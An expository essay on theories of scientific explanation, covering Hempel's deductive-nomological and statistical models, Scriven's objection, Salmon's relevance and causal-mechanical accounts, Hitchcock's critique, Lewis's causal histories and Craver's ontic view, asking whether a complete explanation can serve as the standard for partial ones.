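# Ideal explanations and the deductive-nomological model: is there a complete explanation against which partial ones can be judged?

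## The deductive-nomological model and the idea of a complete explanation

In the philosophy of science, an explanation answers a question of the form "why is it the case that p?", where p is some fact, such as a planet's position or a patient's recovery. Most answers people give name a cause or two and leave out much else that had to be true for those causes to have their effect. A complete explanation, if there is such a thing, would leave nothing out. Several philosophers have regarded everyday explanations as fragments of complete ones and have proposed judging each fragment against the complete explanation.

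The idea comes mainly from Carl Hempel, whose work with Paul Oppenheim shaped nearly all later discussion of explanation. Wesley Salmon later attacked their account, and Peter Railton kept the idea of a complete explanation but changed what it contains.

### The conditions of the model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divide an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained. The explanans is the set of sentences that explain it, and it contains particular facts (C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ) and general laws (L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ). Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass first and widens the tube. It then rises because the mercury warms too and expands much more than glass does. The particular facts are that the tube is glass,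 that mercury partly fills it and that it went into hot water. The laws concern how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, these sentences entail that the column first falls and then rises.

An explanation of this kind has to meet four conditions:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains at least one general law, and the deduction fails without it.
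- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- The sentences of the explanans are true.

The first condition makes the model deductive and the second makes it nomological, from the Greek word for law, hence the name "deductive-nomological", or DN. The third adds little, because an explanans that entails an observable fact already has testable content. The fourth requires the explanans to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support it, but rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation one year and stop being one the next, when new evidence came in. It seems better to say that such an account was never correct, though people once had good reason to think it was.

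Laws connect the other facts with the outcome. Without them, the heating of the glass would just be something that happened before the mercury moved. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the long 1965 essay that gives the fullest statement of the model, contrasts the law "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which is not a law even if it is true. From the gas law we can infer what would have happened to some oxygen if we had heated it, but the sentence about the board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would have been bald if he had joined. Nor does it explain why any member is bald. Hempel tried several ways of turning this contrast into a definition, found fault with all of them and left the problem open. It remains open, and it matters most outside physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia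 of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Mendel's law of segregation, which biologists routinely use in explanations although it has known exceptions, so either laws can have exceptions or some good explanations do without laws.

### A worked case: the position of Mars

The same encyclopedia entry illustrates the model with the position of Mars. In a version with numbers, the explanandum is that 344 days after its closest approach to the sun, Mars was on the opposite side of its orbit, about 249 million kilometres from the sun.

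The particular facts are the sun's mass, M (1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms), and the position and velocity of Mars at its closest approach, when it is 206.7 million kilometres from the sun and moving at 26.5 kilometres per second at right angles to the line between them. The laws are Newton's. The force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration, and the sun attracts a planet of mass m at distance r with a force of GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two equal gives an acceleration towards the sun of GM/r².

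Two consequences of this complete the calculation. First, v²/2 − GM/r, where v is the planet's speed, is constant throughout the orbit, and for a closed orbit it equals −GM/2a, where a is half the orbit's long axis. At closest approach it is 351 − 642 = −291 (in square kilometres per second squared), so a is 228 million kilometres. The whole axis is then 456 million, and subtracting the 207 million at the near end leaves 249 million at the far end. Second, a full orbit takes 2π√(a³/GM), which is a little over 687 days, so the planet takes about 344 days to travel from the near end to the far end.

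The laws are necessary here, since a distance and a speed on one day entail nothing about a position eleven months later. The encyclopedia also lists the mass of Mars as a premise, but the mass drops out of the calculation. The DN conditions allow this because they require that the deduction need its laws but don't require that it need the particular facts.

The argument also has an unspoken premise that nothing else interfered. Hempel points out that any such calculation assumes, for example, that no comet struck Mars at any time up to the moment in question. Taken strictly, the premise is false, because the other planets also pull on Mars and its path is only roughly an ellipse. The argument can still have true premises if the unspoken one says instead that these other influences are too small to change the result at the precision given, and if the explanandum says "about 249 million kilometres".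 So even in this textbook case, whether the explanation is complete depends on how precisely the fact is stated.

According to Hempel, the deduction explains the outcome by showing that it "was to be expected", given the circumstances and the laws. Salmon later named this idea nomic expectability. It ties explanation closely to prediction, since anyone who had known the premises early enough could have used the same argument to predict where Mars would be.

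### When the laws are statistical

Many laws give only probabilities, so Hempel added a second model, inductive-statistical explanation, for single events that fall under such laws. For example, John Jones has a severe streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. No law makes his recovery certain, but the probability of recovery with penicillin is close to 1, so the premises strongly support the conclusion that he recovers. The model requires this strong support, so Jones's recovery would have no inductive-statistical explanation if fewer than half of such patients recovered.

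Statistical explanations face a difficulty that deductive ones do not. Suppose that Jones's strain of the bacterium is resistant to penicillin. Among patients with resistant strains, the probability of *not* recovering is close to 1. These premises and the earlier ones can all be true, yet they support opposite conclusions. Hempel therefore requires an explanation to use the probability for the narrowest class to which current knowledge assigns the case, unless the extra detail leaves the probability unchanged. He calls this the requirement of maximal specificity. It removes the clash because two acceptable arguments with opposite conclusions would have to give recovery and non-recovery probabilities near 1 within the same class, which is impossible since the two must add up to 1.

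It also makes statistical explanation relative to what people know at the time, as Hempel accepts. A DN argument with true premises is a true explanation whether or not anybody has thought of it, but he says the corresponding idea makes no sense for statistical explanations of single events. So if some basic laws of nature are statistical, as quantum theory suggests, Hempel's account cannot give a single chance event a complete explanation that holds regardless of what people know.

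### Scriven's inkwell

People rarely explain things by deducing them from laws, and in 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven made this an objection to the deductive-nomological model. In his example, you reach for a dictionary, your knee hits the table, the ink bottle tips over, and the ink ruins the carpet. If someone later asks how the carpet was damaged, "I knocked over the ink" is a complete explanation. It mentions no law, and Scriven thought you could not produce one if pressed. The law would have to be a true universal statement about knocks and bottles, without phrases like "hard enough". A caveman could have given the same explanation and been just as sure of it as a physicist.

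Hempel replies that someone who says "The ink stained the carpet because my knee hit the table" is claiming more than that one event followed the other. He argues that the speaker is also claiming that the circumstances were of a kind that generally leads to such a result, and so implicitly that laws connect them. He compares a causal statement that leaves its laws unspecified to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. Such a note becomes more useful as the location is narrowed down.

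He also asks what the explanandum is. If it is only that ink ran out of a full, open bottle when it tipped over, elementary fluid mechanics may well be enough to deduce it. If it is the size and shape of the stain, it can't be deduced from a knock on the table by any known law, but nobody would say that the knock explained the size and shape. The cave-man may well be certain because he assumes that any opaque liquid stains any cloth. In that case he would expect mercury to leave a mark on a rug, and his explanation of the ink stain is false if it rests on the same assumption.

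Scriven also argued that people can be good at identifying causes without knowing any relevant laws. Hempel grants this. An experienced carpenter can judge the area of a circle very well without being able to define area, and the mathematical definition still applies to the circle. When a doctor says that a treatment helped a patient, we check by seeing whether it helps similar patients, so the statement does seem to be about more than that one case.

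That last argument is probably the best of them, but it establishes less than Hempel needs. Results from similar patients suggest that the treatment tends to help. They do not show that each recovery falls under an exceptionless law, or even a statistical law with a high probability. Scriven's opponents can fairly say that a causal claim commits the speaker to some generalization, but whether that generalization is a law in the DN model's sense is a separate question.

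### Two readings of the reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, which the entry on twentieth-century theories has replaced, calls this the "hidden structure" argument and distinguishes two readings of it. Both start from a longer argument underlying the short sentence about the knee: Whenever a knee strikes a table with an inkwell on it, and certain further conditions K hold (the blow is forceful enough, and so on), the inkwell tips over. My knee struck such a table and K held. Therefore the inkwell tipped over.

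On one reading, the short explanation is already a DN explanation. It contains this long argument implicitly, and analysis only makes it explicit. On the other reading, the short explanation only conveys part of the long argument or points towards it. The long argument is then the ideal by which we judge the short one, and would ideally replace it.

Hempel's text gives some support to both. He says that causal explanations implicitly claim that there are laws, and also that a causal statement with unspecified laws is something like a programme or a sketch for an explanation. But the first reading is about what people mean, and many people who talk sensibly about spilt ink have no notion of a law of nature or of a valid deduction. The older encyclopedia entry adds that an explanation is supposed to give understanding, and it is hard to see how a structure that neither speaker nor listener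 is aware of could give them any.

One could retreat to the claim that the speaker asserts only that *some* suitable law exists. This is closest to Hempel's own paraphrase of "because", but it gives up most of the first reading. A statement that a law exists does not contain the law, just as a note about a hidden treasure does not contain the treasure. The full argument is then outside the speaker's explanation, and only the idea of measuring the explanation against it remains.

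The second reading requires much less of speakers, but its defenders must specify which long argument is the ideal. The version with K is one candidate. Another would use the classical physics of collisions and of liquids outside their containers, and a third would use some more fundamental theory of matter. All three correspond to the same remark about a knee. Defenders must also explain why resembling any of these arguments should make the remark a better explanation. Railton's later theory develops this second reading, so the same questions apply to it.

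### Ways of being incomplete

If actual explanations fall short of the model, it helps to know how. Hempel distinguishes several cases.

An *elliptical* explanation leaves out things that everyone takes for granted. For example, "the butter melted because someone put it in a hot frying pan" omits the laws about melting and the rest of the circumstances. Anyone could supply these, and the result would be a full DN argument. Hempel calls this kind of incompleteness harmless.

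A *partial* explanation has a more serious gap, which remains even after everything tacit has been stated. Hempel's example comes from Freud, who found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct date in September. Freud had few patients at the time and was expecting one on 20 October, and he explained the slip as expressing a wish that she were already there. Even if he had this wish, and it is a general law that slips of the pen express such wishes, it follows only that his slip would take *some* form that expressed the wish, not that he would write that particular date in that particular place. The explanans accounts for the slip's belonging to the wide class of wish-expressing slips, but not to the much narrower class specified in the explanandum.

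By contrast, an explanation is *deductively complete* when its explanans entails the explanandum exactly as stated. Every DN explanation is complete in this sense. Hempel treats statistical explanations as complete in their own way when the explanans gives the stated explanandum the specified probability, and does not regard them as failed attempts at deductive completeness.

Hempel says that partial explanations can be weaker or stronger depending on how narrow a class they reach, so it would be natural to rank them this way. But he also shows in a footnote that the form of a partial explanation guarantees little. Suppose we can explain why a thing has property F, and it also happens to have an unrelated property G. The explanation entails that the thing is "F or G", and the class of things that are F or G includes the class of things that are G. So, formally, we have a partial explanation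 of its being G, but it tells us nothing about G. Overlap with a complete explanation is evidently not enough to make a partial one illuminating.

An *explanation sketch* is looser still, giving only an outline that further research might develop into a proper argument. Hempel and Oppenheim had described cases like this in 1948. In one, a car overturned because a tyre burst at speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, and the relevant laws and conditions are not obvious, unlike those that explain why sugar disappears in hot tea. Hempel admits there is no strict test for telling a sketch from an elliptical or a partial explanation. One has to judge what the speaker meant and what the audience could take for granted.

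### The comparison with proof

This classification draws on a comparison with mathematics. Logicians have an exact definition of proof, but the proofs mathematicians publish rarely satisfy it because they skip steps and leave premises unstated. The definition is still useful because it lets one ask whether the gaps in a proof can be filled. In many attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates, they could not. Hempel wanted the DN model to play a similar, though more modest, role for explanation.

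The comparison also shows what Hempel meant by calling his concept of explanation nonpragmatic. A pragmatic concept, in his usage, refers to particular people. An argument that convinces a beginner may not convince a mathematician, but whether it is a valid proof in a given system depends on neither of them. Hempel gives the example of a man who could not understand why his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. This account satisfied the man, but whether there are laws that make it work likewise does not depend on him.

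The analogy with mathematical proof works well for deciding whether a partial explanation is acceptable, but it less clearly supports ranking partial explanations by how close they come to the complete one. Mathematicians do not generally rate a published proof by the share of formal steps it includes, and a proof that included more of them would often be harder to read and no more valid. If explanation is like proof in this respect, the complete explanation can be used to check that a partial one is acceptable, but it does not determine which of two partial explanations is better.

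### Complete explanations of events and of facts

Historians and philosophers have sometimes asked whether any individual event has a complete explanation. Hempel thinks the question is ambiguous because "event" has two meanings. One is what he calls a concrete event, which we pick out with a noun phrase such as "the eruption of Mt. Vesuvius in A.D. 79". Explaining a concrete event completely would presumably mean explaining every aspect of it. For the eruption, that would include the path of the lava, its temperature at each point and every detail of the damage to Pompeii. It would also include the fact that the remains of certain victims are on show in a museum in Naples, and even everything that anyone has written about the eruption.

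Hempel concludes that the demand is pointless, for two reasons. The first is that the eruption has infinitely many aspects, so nobody could describe them all, let alone explain them. By itself this might show only that a complete explanation is too long for us to give. Perhaps each aspect has its own explanation, and the complete explanation of the eruption is all of these together. The second, more damaging reason is that there seems to be no clear way to say which facts are *not* aspects of the eruption. If the museum in Naples counts, it is hard to see where to stop, and a request to explain everything about the event then has no definite content.

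Neither reason applies to a single stated fact. A sentence can fully express the fact that the eruption lasted so many hours, or that it killed more than a thousand people in Pompeii. We can ask why such a fact holds, and an explanans either entails it or does not. Hempel rejects on similar grounds Scriven's suggestion that an acceptable explanation must accommodate everything known about the circumstances of the phenomenon. We can explain how a bridge was destroyed in wartime without accounting for where every fragment landed. Which aspect of an event we want explained depends on the context of the inquiry. Hempel holds that once we have stated that aspect, the context no longer affects what counts as explaining it.

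A fact can have more than one complete explanation in this sense. If someone heats a copper rod while stretching it, the rod lengthens. We can deduce that it lengthened from the law that copper rods lengthen when heated, or from the law that they lengthen under stress. Each deduction is a complete explanation of why the rod got longer, although it leaves out the factor that the other relies on. We need both factors only to explain why the rod lengthened by a certain amount. The present state of a deterministic system has infinitely many complete explanations, because we can start the deduction from any earlier state.

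A complete explanation does not explain its own premises either. An account that explained every law and fact it used would have what Hempel calls explanatory closure, and it would never end. At any stage of science, the most basic laws remain unexplained, though there may be excellent evidence for them.

### Two questions about the ideal

Hempel held that all adequate scientific explanations rest on laws, but he did not say that each fact has a complete explanation. He warned against confusing his view with the claim that every phenomenon has an explanation, and he doubted that this claim could have a clear meaning. The copper rod raises another problem. Someone who wants *the* complete explanation of its lengthening, and not merely *a* complete one, must say why the explanation should include both the heating and the stress but leave out the rod's colour.

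The second question is whether the ideal or the standards come first. Perhaps an explanation is good because it is close to the complete one. We could then describe the complete explanation first and use it to work out which partial explanations are better. Or perhaps we already value certain features in explanations, such as relevance, simplicity and generality, which philosophers call explanatory virtues, and the ideal explanation is just the one that has most of them. In that case, the ideal could sum up our standards but not justify them.

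One of Hempel's own examples makes the second option hard to dismiss. A piece of ice floats in a beaker, and the water level stays the same as the ice melts. We can deduce this from Archimedes' principle, the conservation of mass and a few other laws, or from the single narrow law that whenever ice floats in a glass of water at room temperature, the level does not change as the ice melts. Both arguments satisfy the DN conditions and are deductively complete. Hempel nevertheless says that confining explanations to such narrow laws would neglect an important aim of science, finding laws of broad scope. The wider theory also covers boats on water and marble on mercury. His preference for it is reasonable, but it comes from the value of generality, since the two arguments are equally complete.

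Calling the ideal "objective" can blur this second question, because there are two things the ideal might be independent of. One is what people think. DN explanation is independent in this sense, since whether an argument meets Hempel's conditions doesn't depend on what anyone believes or finds satisfying. Friedman (1974) observed that defenders of the model sometimes seem to exclude understanding from the philosophy of explanation altogether, on the ground that it is psychological and varies from person to person.

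A standard can be independent of what anyone believes without being independent of the explanatory virtues. For example, we can find the shortest valid derivation of a fact in a given formal system just by counting, but we would call it the best only if we already thought brevity was a merit. Even the rule that a DN argument must need its laws looks like a modest requirement of relevance, since it excludes laws that the derivation could do without. So a complete explanation might exist regardless of what anyone believes, and it could still be impossible to say what belongs in it without first deciding what makes an explanation good.

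## Salmon's critique and the view that the full explanation is in the world

Wesley Salmon's main complaint about the DN model was that an argument can satisfy all of its conditions and still explain nothing. Two examples have provided most of the support for this claim.

### Two complete arguments that explain nothing

A 12-metre flagpole on level ground casts a 16-metre shadow when the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. The pole's height divided by the shadow's length is therefore the tangent of the sun's angle, 0.75. So the height, the angle and the law about light entail the shadow's length (12 ÷ 0.75 = 16), and they also explain it.

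We can also use the same law to deduce from the shadow's length and the sun's angle that the pole is 12 metres high (16 × 0.75 = 12). This argument meets every DN condition: the conclusion follows from the premises, the premises include a law about light that the deduction needs, and they are testable and true. Yet the pole is 12 metres high because somebody made it that high, not because its shadow is 16 metres long. The shadow does show that the height "was to be expected", and a surveyor could use it to find out the height, but finding out a fact is different from explaining it.

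The other example is Salmon's own. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant. John Jones is a male who has regularly taken his wife's pills. Therefore John Jones has failed to become pregnant. Again the premises are true and testable, and the conclusion follows from them. The pills had nothing to do with Jones's failure to become pregnant, but the deduction needs both the generalization and the fact that he took them, because the generalization covers only males who take the pills.

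The generalization has no exceptions, and it supports the kind of inference Hempel used to distinguish the gas law from the sentence about the bald school board: if Jones's neighbour had taken the pills, he wouldn't have become pregnant either. A defender of the model could still deny that the generalization is a law but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, would need a principled and generally accepted reason, and Hempel had left the definition of a law open.

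In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis explains why it is not enough to forbid particular facts that the deduction doesn't need. We don't need the fact about the pills if we cite the law that no male becomes pregnant, but we do need it if we cite the weaker law that no male who takes the pills becomes pregnant. By choosing a weak enough law, we can make almost any irrelevant fact necessary to the deduction. Lewis adds a case in which the premise is an effect of the real cause. Suppose that only a certain broadcast could have put a beer advertisement on my television, and that the same broadcast would put it on yours. We can then deduce that the advertisement appeared on your screen from its appearance on mine, although neither appearance caused the other.

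All these arguments are deductively complete in Hempel's sense, so nothing is missing from them by the model's standard. They fail as explanations because they cite the wrong things. So closeness to a complete DN argument is no merit in an explanation unless we can first tell which complete arguments are explanatory. Salmon concluded that explanations are not arguments at all, writing that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A less radical response would be to keep expectability as part of explanation and add a further condition.

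### Dividing a population until nothing more matters

Salmon's first replacement, the statistical-relevance model of 1971, holds that explanation consists entirely of statistical relevance. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a population A if the probability of B among the members of A with C differs from the probability of B in A as a whole. In symbols, P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

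Salmon's example is again recovery from a streptococcal infection. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with the infection, 600 recover within a week. Half of the group take penicillin, and in each half one patient in five has a resistant strain.

| Group | Patients | Quick recoveries | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, ordinary strain | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| Penicillin, resistant strain | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
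| No penicillin, ordinary strain | 400 | 160 | 0.4 |
| No penicillin, resistant strain | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

We start with the whole population, where the probability of a quick recovery is 0.6. Dividing it by treatment gives 0.8 for those who took penicillin (400 out of 500) and 0.4 for those who did not (200 out of 500), so treatment is relevant. Dividing the treated patients by strain gives 0.9 for those with an ordinary strain and 0.4 for the rest, so strain is relevant among them. Among the untreated it makes no difference. Three of the four groups have the same probability, so we merge them. This leaves treated patients with an ordinary strain, at 0.9, and everyone else, at 0.4. If dividing either group further, by age or eye colour or anything else, would leave its probability unchanged, Salmon calls the result a homogeneous partition.

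The explanation of one patient's quick recovery then has three parts: the probability of quick recovery in the whole population (0.6), the groups in the partition with their probabilities (0.9 and 0.4), and the group to which the patient belongs. John Jones's pills are irrelevant because the probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without them. The pills are relevant among women because they change the probability of pregnancy.

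Salmon's model, unlike Hempel's statistical model, does not require a high probability. It explains a quick recovery in the 0.4 group just as well as one in the 0.9 group. The same information also explains why one patient in the 0.4 group recovered quickly and another did not. Salmon accepted this, though he admitted that many people would find it odd. If the outcome within the group really is a matter of chance, nothing further distinguishes the two patients, and someone who knows the partition and the probabilities knows everything about why either outcome occurred.

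The model also changes what completeness means. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity covered only the factors known at the time. Salmon's partition has to be homogeneous with respect to every factor, known or unknown, so whether it is complete is a matter of fact, even if nobody can tell. We are surely a long way from a complete partition for streptococcal infections. If recovery is ultimately deterministic, the division would have to continue until every group had a recovery probability of 0 or 1. According to the encyclopedia entry, the statistical models that social scientists use for juvenile delinquency, another of Salmon's examples, also come nowhere near homogeneity.

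Salmon abandoned the model for a different reason, namely that statistics do not determine causes. If B causes both A and C, the three can show the same pattern of statistical relevance as they would if A caused B and B caused C. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, gives an everyday example that he credits to Ellis Crasnow. A businesswoman usually takes the 8:00 bus, reaches her office at 9:00 and makes herself instant coffee. On some days she takes the 7:00 bus, and on those days she finds freshly brewed coffee and a visiting colleague when she arrives. Her taking the 7:00 bus meets some of the statistical conditions for a common cause of the coffee and the colleague's arrival, but it causes neither. The common cause is an appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before.

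### Processes and interactions

Salmon recalls in *Scientific Explanation: Causation and Unification* (1990) that by 1980 he no longer thought statistical concepts alone could account for causation. His causal-mechanical model describes the world as a network of causal processes that meet in causal interactions.

In this model, a process is a path through space and time along which properties stay fairly continuous. Moving baseballs, light beams and shadows are all processes, but only some processes carry causal influence. Salmon's test for these was whether the process can transmit a mark. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball as it flies, without further intervention. But if someone swings a laser so that its spot sweeps across a very distant wall, a filter held in front of one part of the wall dims the spot only there. The spot can move faster than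 light. Salmon calls it a pseudo-process, and nobody could use it to send a message from one end of the wall to the other.

A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and each undergoes a lasting change that it would not have undergone otherwise. Two cars that collide, for example, are left with dents. Two light beams that cross distort each other where they overlap but then continue unchanged, so their crossing is not a causal interaction. Interactions need not be deterministic. When an energetic photon hits an electron, physics gives only probabilities for the angles at which the two fly apart.

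On Salmon's view, to explain an event is to trace the processes and interactions that led up to it (the etiological aspect) and to describe those that make it up (the constitutive aspect). Hempel had summed up explanation as showing *that* things fit into a *nomic* nexus, or network of laws. Salmon proposed instead that explanation shows *how* they fit into a *causal* nexus.

This view handles the bus example because a causal process connects the woman's boarding at 7:00 with her early arrival, but no such process connects the coffee with her early arrival. It also gives a plausible account of the flagpole, since sunlight meets the pole on its way to the ground and no process runs back from the shadow to fix the pole's height.

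The complete explanation of an event would presumably be the whole causal network in its past, together with its inner workings. The network exists whether or not anyone maps it, and Salmon defines processes and interactions without mentioning simplicity, generality or any other virtue of explanations. It therefore looks like a good candidate for an ideal we could describe before saying what makes an explanation good.

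### The blue chalk

Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, uses a game of pool to show a serious defect in the candidate. A player chalks her cue stick with blue chalk and hits the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The stick gives the cue ball both momentum and a blue spot, but only the momentum helps to explain why the eight ball went in.

Salmon's model cannot distinguish the spot from the momentum. The stick's contact with the ball is a causal interaction, and the moving ball is a causal process because it can transmit a mark. But the spot and the momentum are both marks, since the ball got each from the stick and kept it while rolling. The network connects stick, cue ball and eight ball in the right order, but it doesn't show that the momentum is relevant and the colour is not. According to Hitchcock, relevance holds between *properties* of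 what happens at different places and times, whereas the network connects only the places and times.

Salmon's own counterexamples arise again in this way. Pills do interact with John Jones's body when he swallows them. Another standard case against Hempel concerns table salt that dissolves in water after a witch casts a dissolving spell on it. If she touches the salt with her wand during the spell, her touch is also a causal interaction, but the spell is still irrelevant to the dissolving.

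By then, Salmon had changed his definitions, partly because some shadows seemed to transmit marks. If a branch dents the roof of a moving truck, the truck's shadow changes shape and keeps its new shape as it moves. So Salmon (1994) defined causal processes as those that transmit a physical quantity such as momentum, energy or electric charge, which stays constant unless an interaction changes it. (He later settled on conserved quantities, following Phil Dowe.) Hitchcock answers that the new definition doesn't help with relevance. A rolling cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and charge, but only the linear momentum matters to where the eight ball ends up.

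Salmon accepted the criticism. He had made the same complaint about relevance against Hempel and, with Philip Kitcher, against Bas van Fraassen. He compared his network to a map of a telephone system that shows the lines and connections but not the messages. He revised his view to say that an explanation needs both connecting processes and statistical relevance. When a baseball breaks a window, air molecules and the players' shouts also reach the glass, but windows seldom break when only shouts reach them. According to the encyclopedia entry, the combination may not always work, because each half leaves some causal questions open and the other half may not settle them.

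Hitchcock suggests asking instead what would have happened without the factor cited. The eight ball would still have gone in without the blue spot, the salt would still have dissolved without the spell, and Jones would still have avoided pregnancy without the pills, so none of these was a difference-maker. He cites James Woodward's proposal that an explanation should let us work out how the outcome would have differed if the initial conditions had been different. Newton's laws let us do this for Mars by giving a different position for a different starting speed. Salmon was wary of claims about what would have happened because their truth often seems to depend on context, and he preferred to base them on observed frequencies.

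Whichever of them is right, the objection affects any ideal that consists of everything in an event's causal past. The full network in the pool game includes both the momentum and the chalk, so to turn it into an explanation, we have to add which properties mattered. This need not make the ideal subjective, since it is a fact about the world that the chalk made no difference. But we do need one explanatory virtue, relevance, before we can say what the complete explanation contains.

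### Three conceptions of explanation

In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon looks back on these disputes and distinguishes three ideas of what explaining is. He developed them from papers by Alberto Coffa and D. H. Mellor.

- On the *epistemic* conception, at least in Hempel's version, an explanation is an argument that shows the event was to be expected.
- On the *modal* conception, an explanation shows that the event had to happen.
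- On the *ontic* conception, an explanation fits the event into the patterns that exist in the world, whether or not these make the event likely.

In a deterministic world the three conceptions agree, because an event that fits exceptionless laws also had to happen and was predictable in principle. They disagree about chance events. An atom of radon-222 has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within 3.825 days, and so a chance of less than 1 per cent in any given hour. Suppose one decays in the next hour. The decay has no explanation on Hempel's version of the epistemic conception, because nobody should have expected it, and none on the modal conception, because it did not have to happen. Mellor suggested that a high probability might count as partial necessity, but Salmon thought any measure of this would be arbitrary, and the suggestion would hardly help with a probability under 1 per cent.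 On the ontic conception we can explain the decay by giving the laws and the true chance, however low it is.

Salmon noticed that Hempel expressed two of these ideas in one essay, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. Near the beginning, Hempel says that a DN explanation shows that a phenomenon was to be expected, and at the end he says that explanations show that phenomena fit into a nomic nexus. Railton, whose ideal explanatory text Salmon later took up, argued that these ideas can conflict when events are improbable, and that Hempel should have kept the appeal to laws but dropped the requirement that the event was to be expected.

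The three conceptions do not all answer the same question. Peña and Wright (2023), in *The Nature and Norms of Scientific Explanation*, use Alisa Bokulich's distinction between a conception of what explanations *are* and an account of how they *work*. Salmon held an ontic conception and a causal account, while Hempel held an epistemic conception and an account based on laws. The modal view is better understood as an account, because it leaves open whether an argument or something in the world shows an event's necessity. Given this distinction, one can agree with Salmon that explaining an event means dealing with its causes and still deny that the causes are themselves the explanation.

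### Lewis's causal histories

Lewis gives the clearest description of what a full causal explanation would contain. In his example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, perhaps going back for ever. Between any two links in a causal chain there are further links. For instance, the corner and the other car caused a swerve, and the swerve and the ice caused a skid. The chains also branch, since the driver's childhood may have led to both the drinking and the neglected tyre.

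Lewis calls the whole structure the event's causal history. It consists of the event itself, all its parts, and every event on which anything in the history depends. One event depends on another if it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without the other. So the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother belongs to the history of the crash, although nobody investigating the crash would mention it. When people disagree about "the" cause of a crash, they usually disagree about which part of the history is most salient for their purposes.

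His main thesis is that anyone who explains an event gives information about its causal history. The information can be the name of a cause, but it can also be very abstract or negative. If a CIA man was present when a head of state dropped dead, someone who explains this as "just coincidence" is saying that the recent causal history contains no plot. Even the doctor in the old joke, who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", gives a little information. He rules out the possibility that opium is inert and that the merchants secretly give each customer a real sleeping drug.

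The strongest true proposition about an event's causal history includes all the others, and Lewis calls it the whole explanation. It may be too long for any finite language, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey it. Every actual explanation is therefore partial. Lewis answers Hempel's comparison with a note about hidden treasure by saying that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the sea floor. We will never find all of it, but every coin is worth having and is also a clue to where others may be. On this view, a DN argument has no special status, even when it cites real causes. It completes one set of causes that were together sufficient for the event, but other information can complete a set of seventeen causes, or a set that goes back to the nineteenth century.

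Lewis's account handles relevance better than Salmon's network does. The cue ball's getting a blue spot is not in the causal history of the winning shot, because the shot would have succeeded without it. Lewis also answers the view that the virtues come first. Philosophers have wanted good explanations to show that events were probable, or that simple and powerful laws governed them. Lewis says that an explanation should show these things only if they are true. Requiring them in general would be like requiring every good explanation of current events to reveal the CIA at work. The remaining merits (being true, well founded, informative, new to the listener, on the point that interests the listener, and easy to follow) are merits of information about any large structure, and Lewis says they would apply equally to information about Melbourne's tram and rail network.

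Lewis's thesis has trouble with explanations that don't seem to be causal. For example, a collapsing star stops collapsing because a principle of quantum physics allows no denser state. Lewis says this is still information about causes, because we learn from it that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. His reply is consistent, but if learning that there were no further causes counts as causal information, it is hard to imagine an explanation that would refute the thesis.

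For Lewis, the causal history is a structure of events in the world, such as skids and births. The whole explanation is the complete true proposition about that structure, so he applies the word "explanation" to the proposition rather than to the events.

### Craver's four senses of "explanation"

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, applies the word to the structure itself. He begins with four things that we might mean by saying that something explains the action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which nerve cells send signals:

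- Jon, a neuroscience teacher, explains it to his class. This is an act of communication.
- The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it. This is the ontic sense.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the membrane's voltage and conductance, explains it. Here the explanation is a text.
- Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains it. In this sense, which Craver admits is strained, the explanation is something in Jon's mind.

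The sentence "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" sounds absurd, which is one sign that the senses differ. Jon explains the action potential by telling people about it, while the flow of ions explains it by producing it. Only the ontic sense requires no teachers, readers or thinkers. It lets us say that some phenomena have explanations nobody has discovered, and that some may have explanations too complex for us ever to understand.

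Craver's main argument is that the other three senses depend on this one. If Jon teaches that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential, his students may follow every word and pass the exam, but he has not explained the action potential to them, because his lecture doesn't match what produces it.

A model can also be true without being explanatory. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the membrane's conductance are surprisingly accurate, but they did not explain how the membrane changes its conductance. Researchers explained that by discovering channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. Brain scanners detect neural activity through changes in blood oxygen, but the activity explains those changes, not the other way round. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but a model of the disease that included finger colour would be a bad one. Craver argues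 that in each case we can tell the explanatory model from the others only by looking at what it describes, not at its logical form.

Craver makes the same point against psychological theories. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that to understand something is to activate a learned pattern in the brain's neural network. Craver imagines an acquaintance called Ike, who belongs to a gang, weighs 210 pounds, left school early, works as a bookie, idolises Johnny Ramone and plays the guitar. Thinking of Ike activates all of this at once. His admiration for Ramone may explain why he plays the guitar, and his gang membership may explain why he is a bookie, but we can't tell from the activated pattern which fact explains which, so we have to look at Ike's life.

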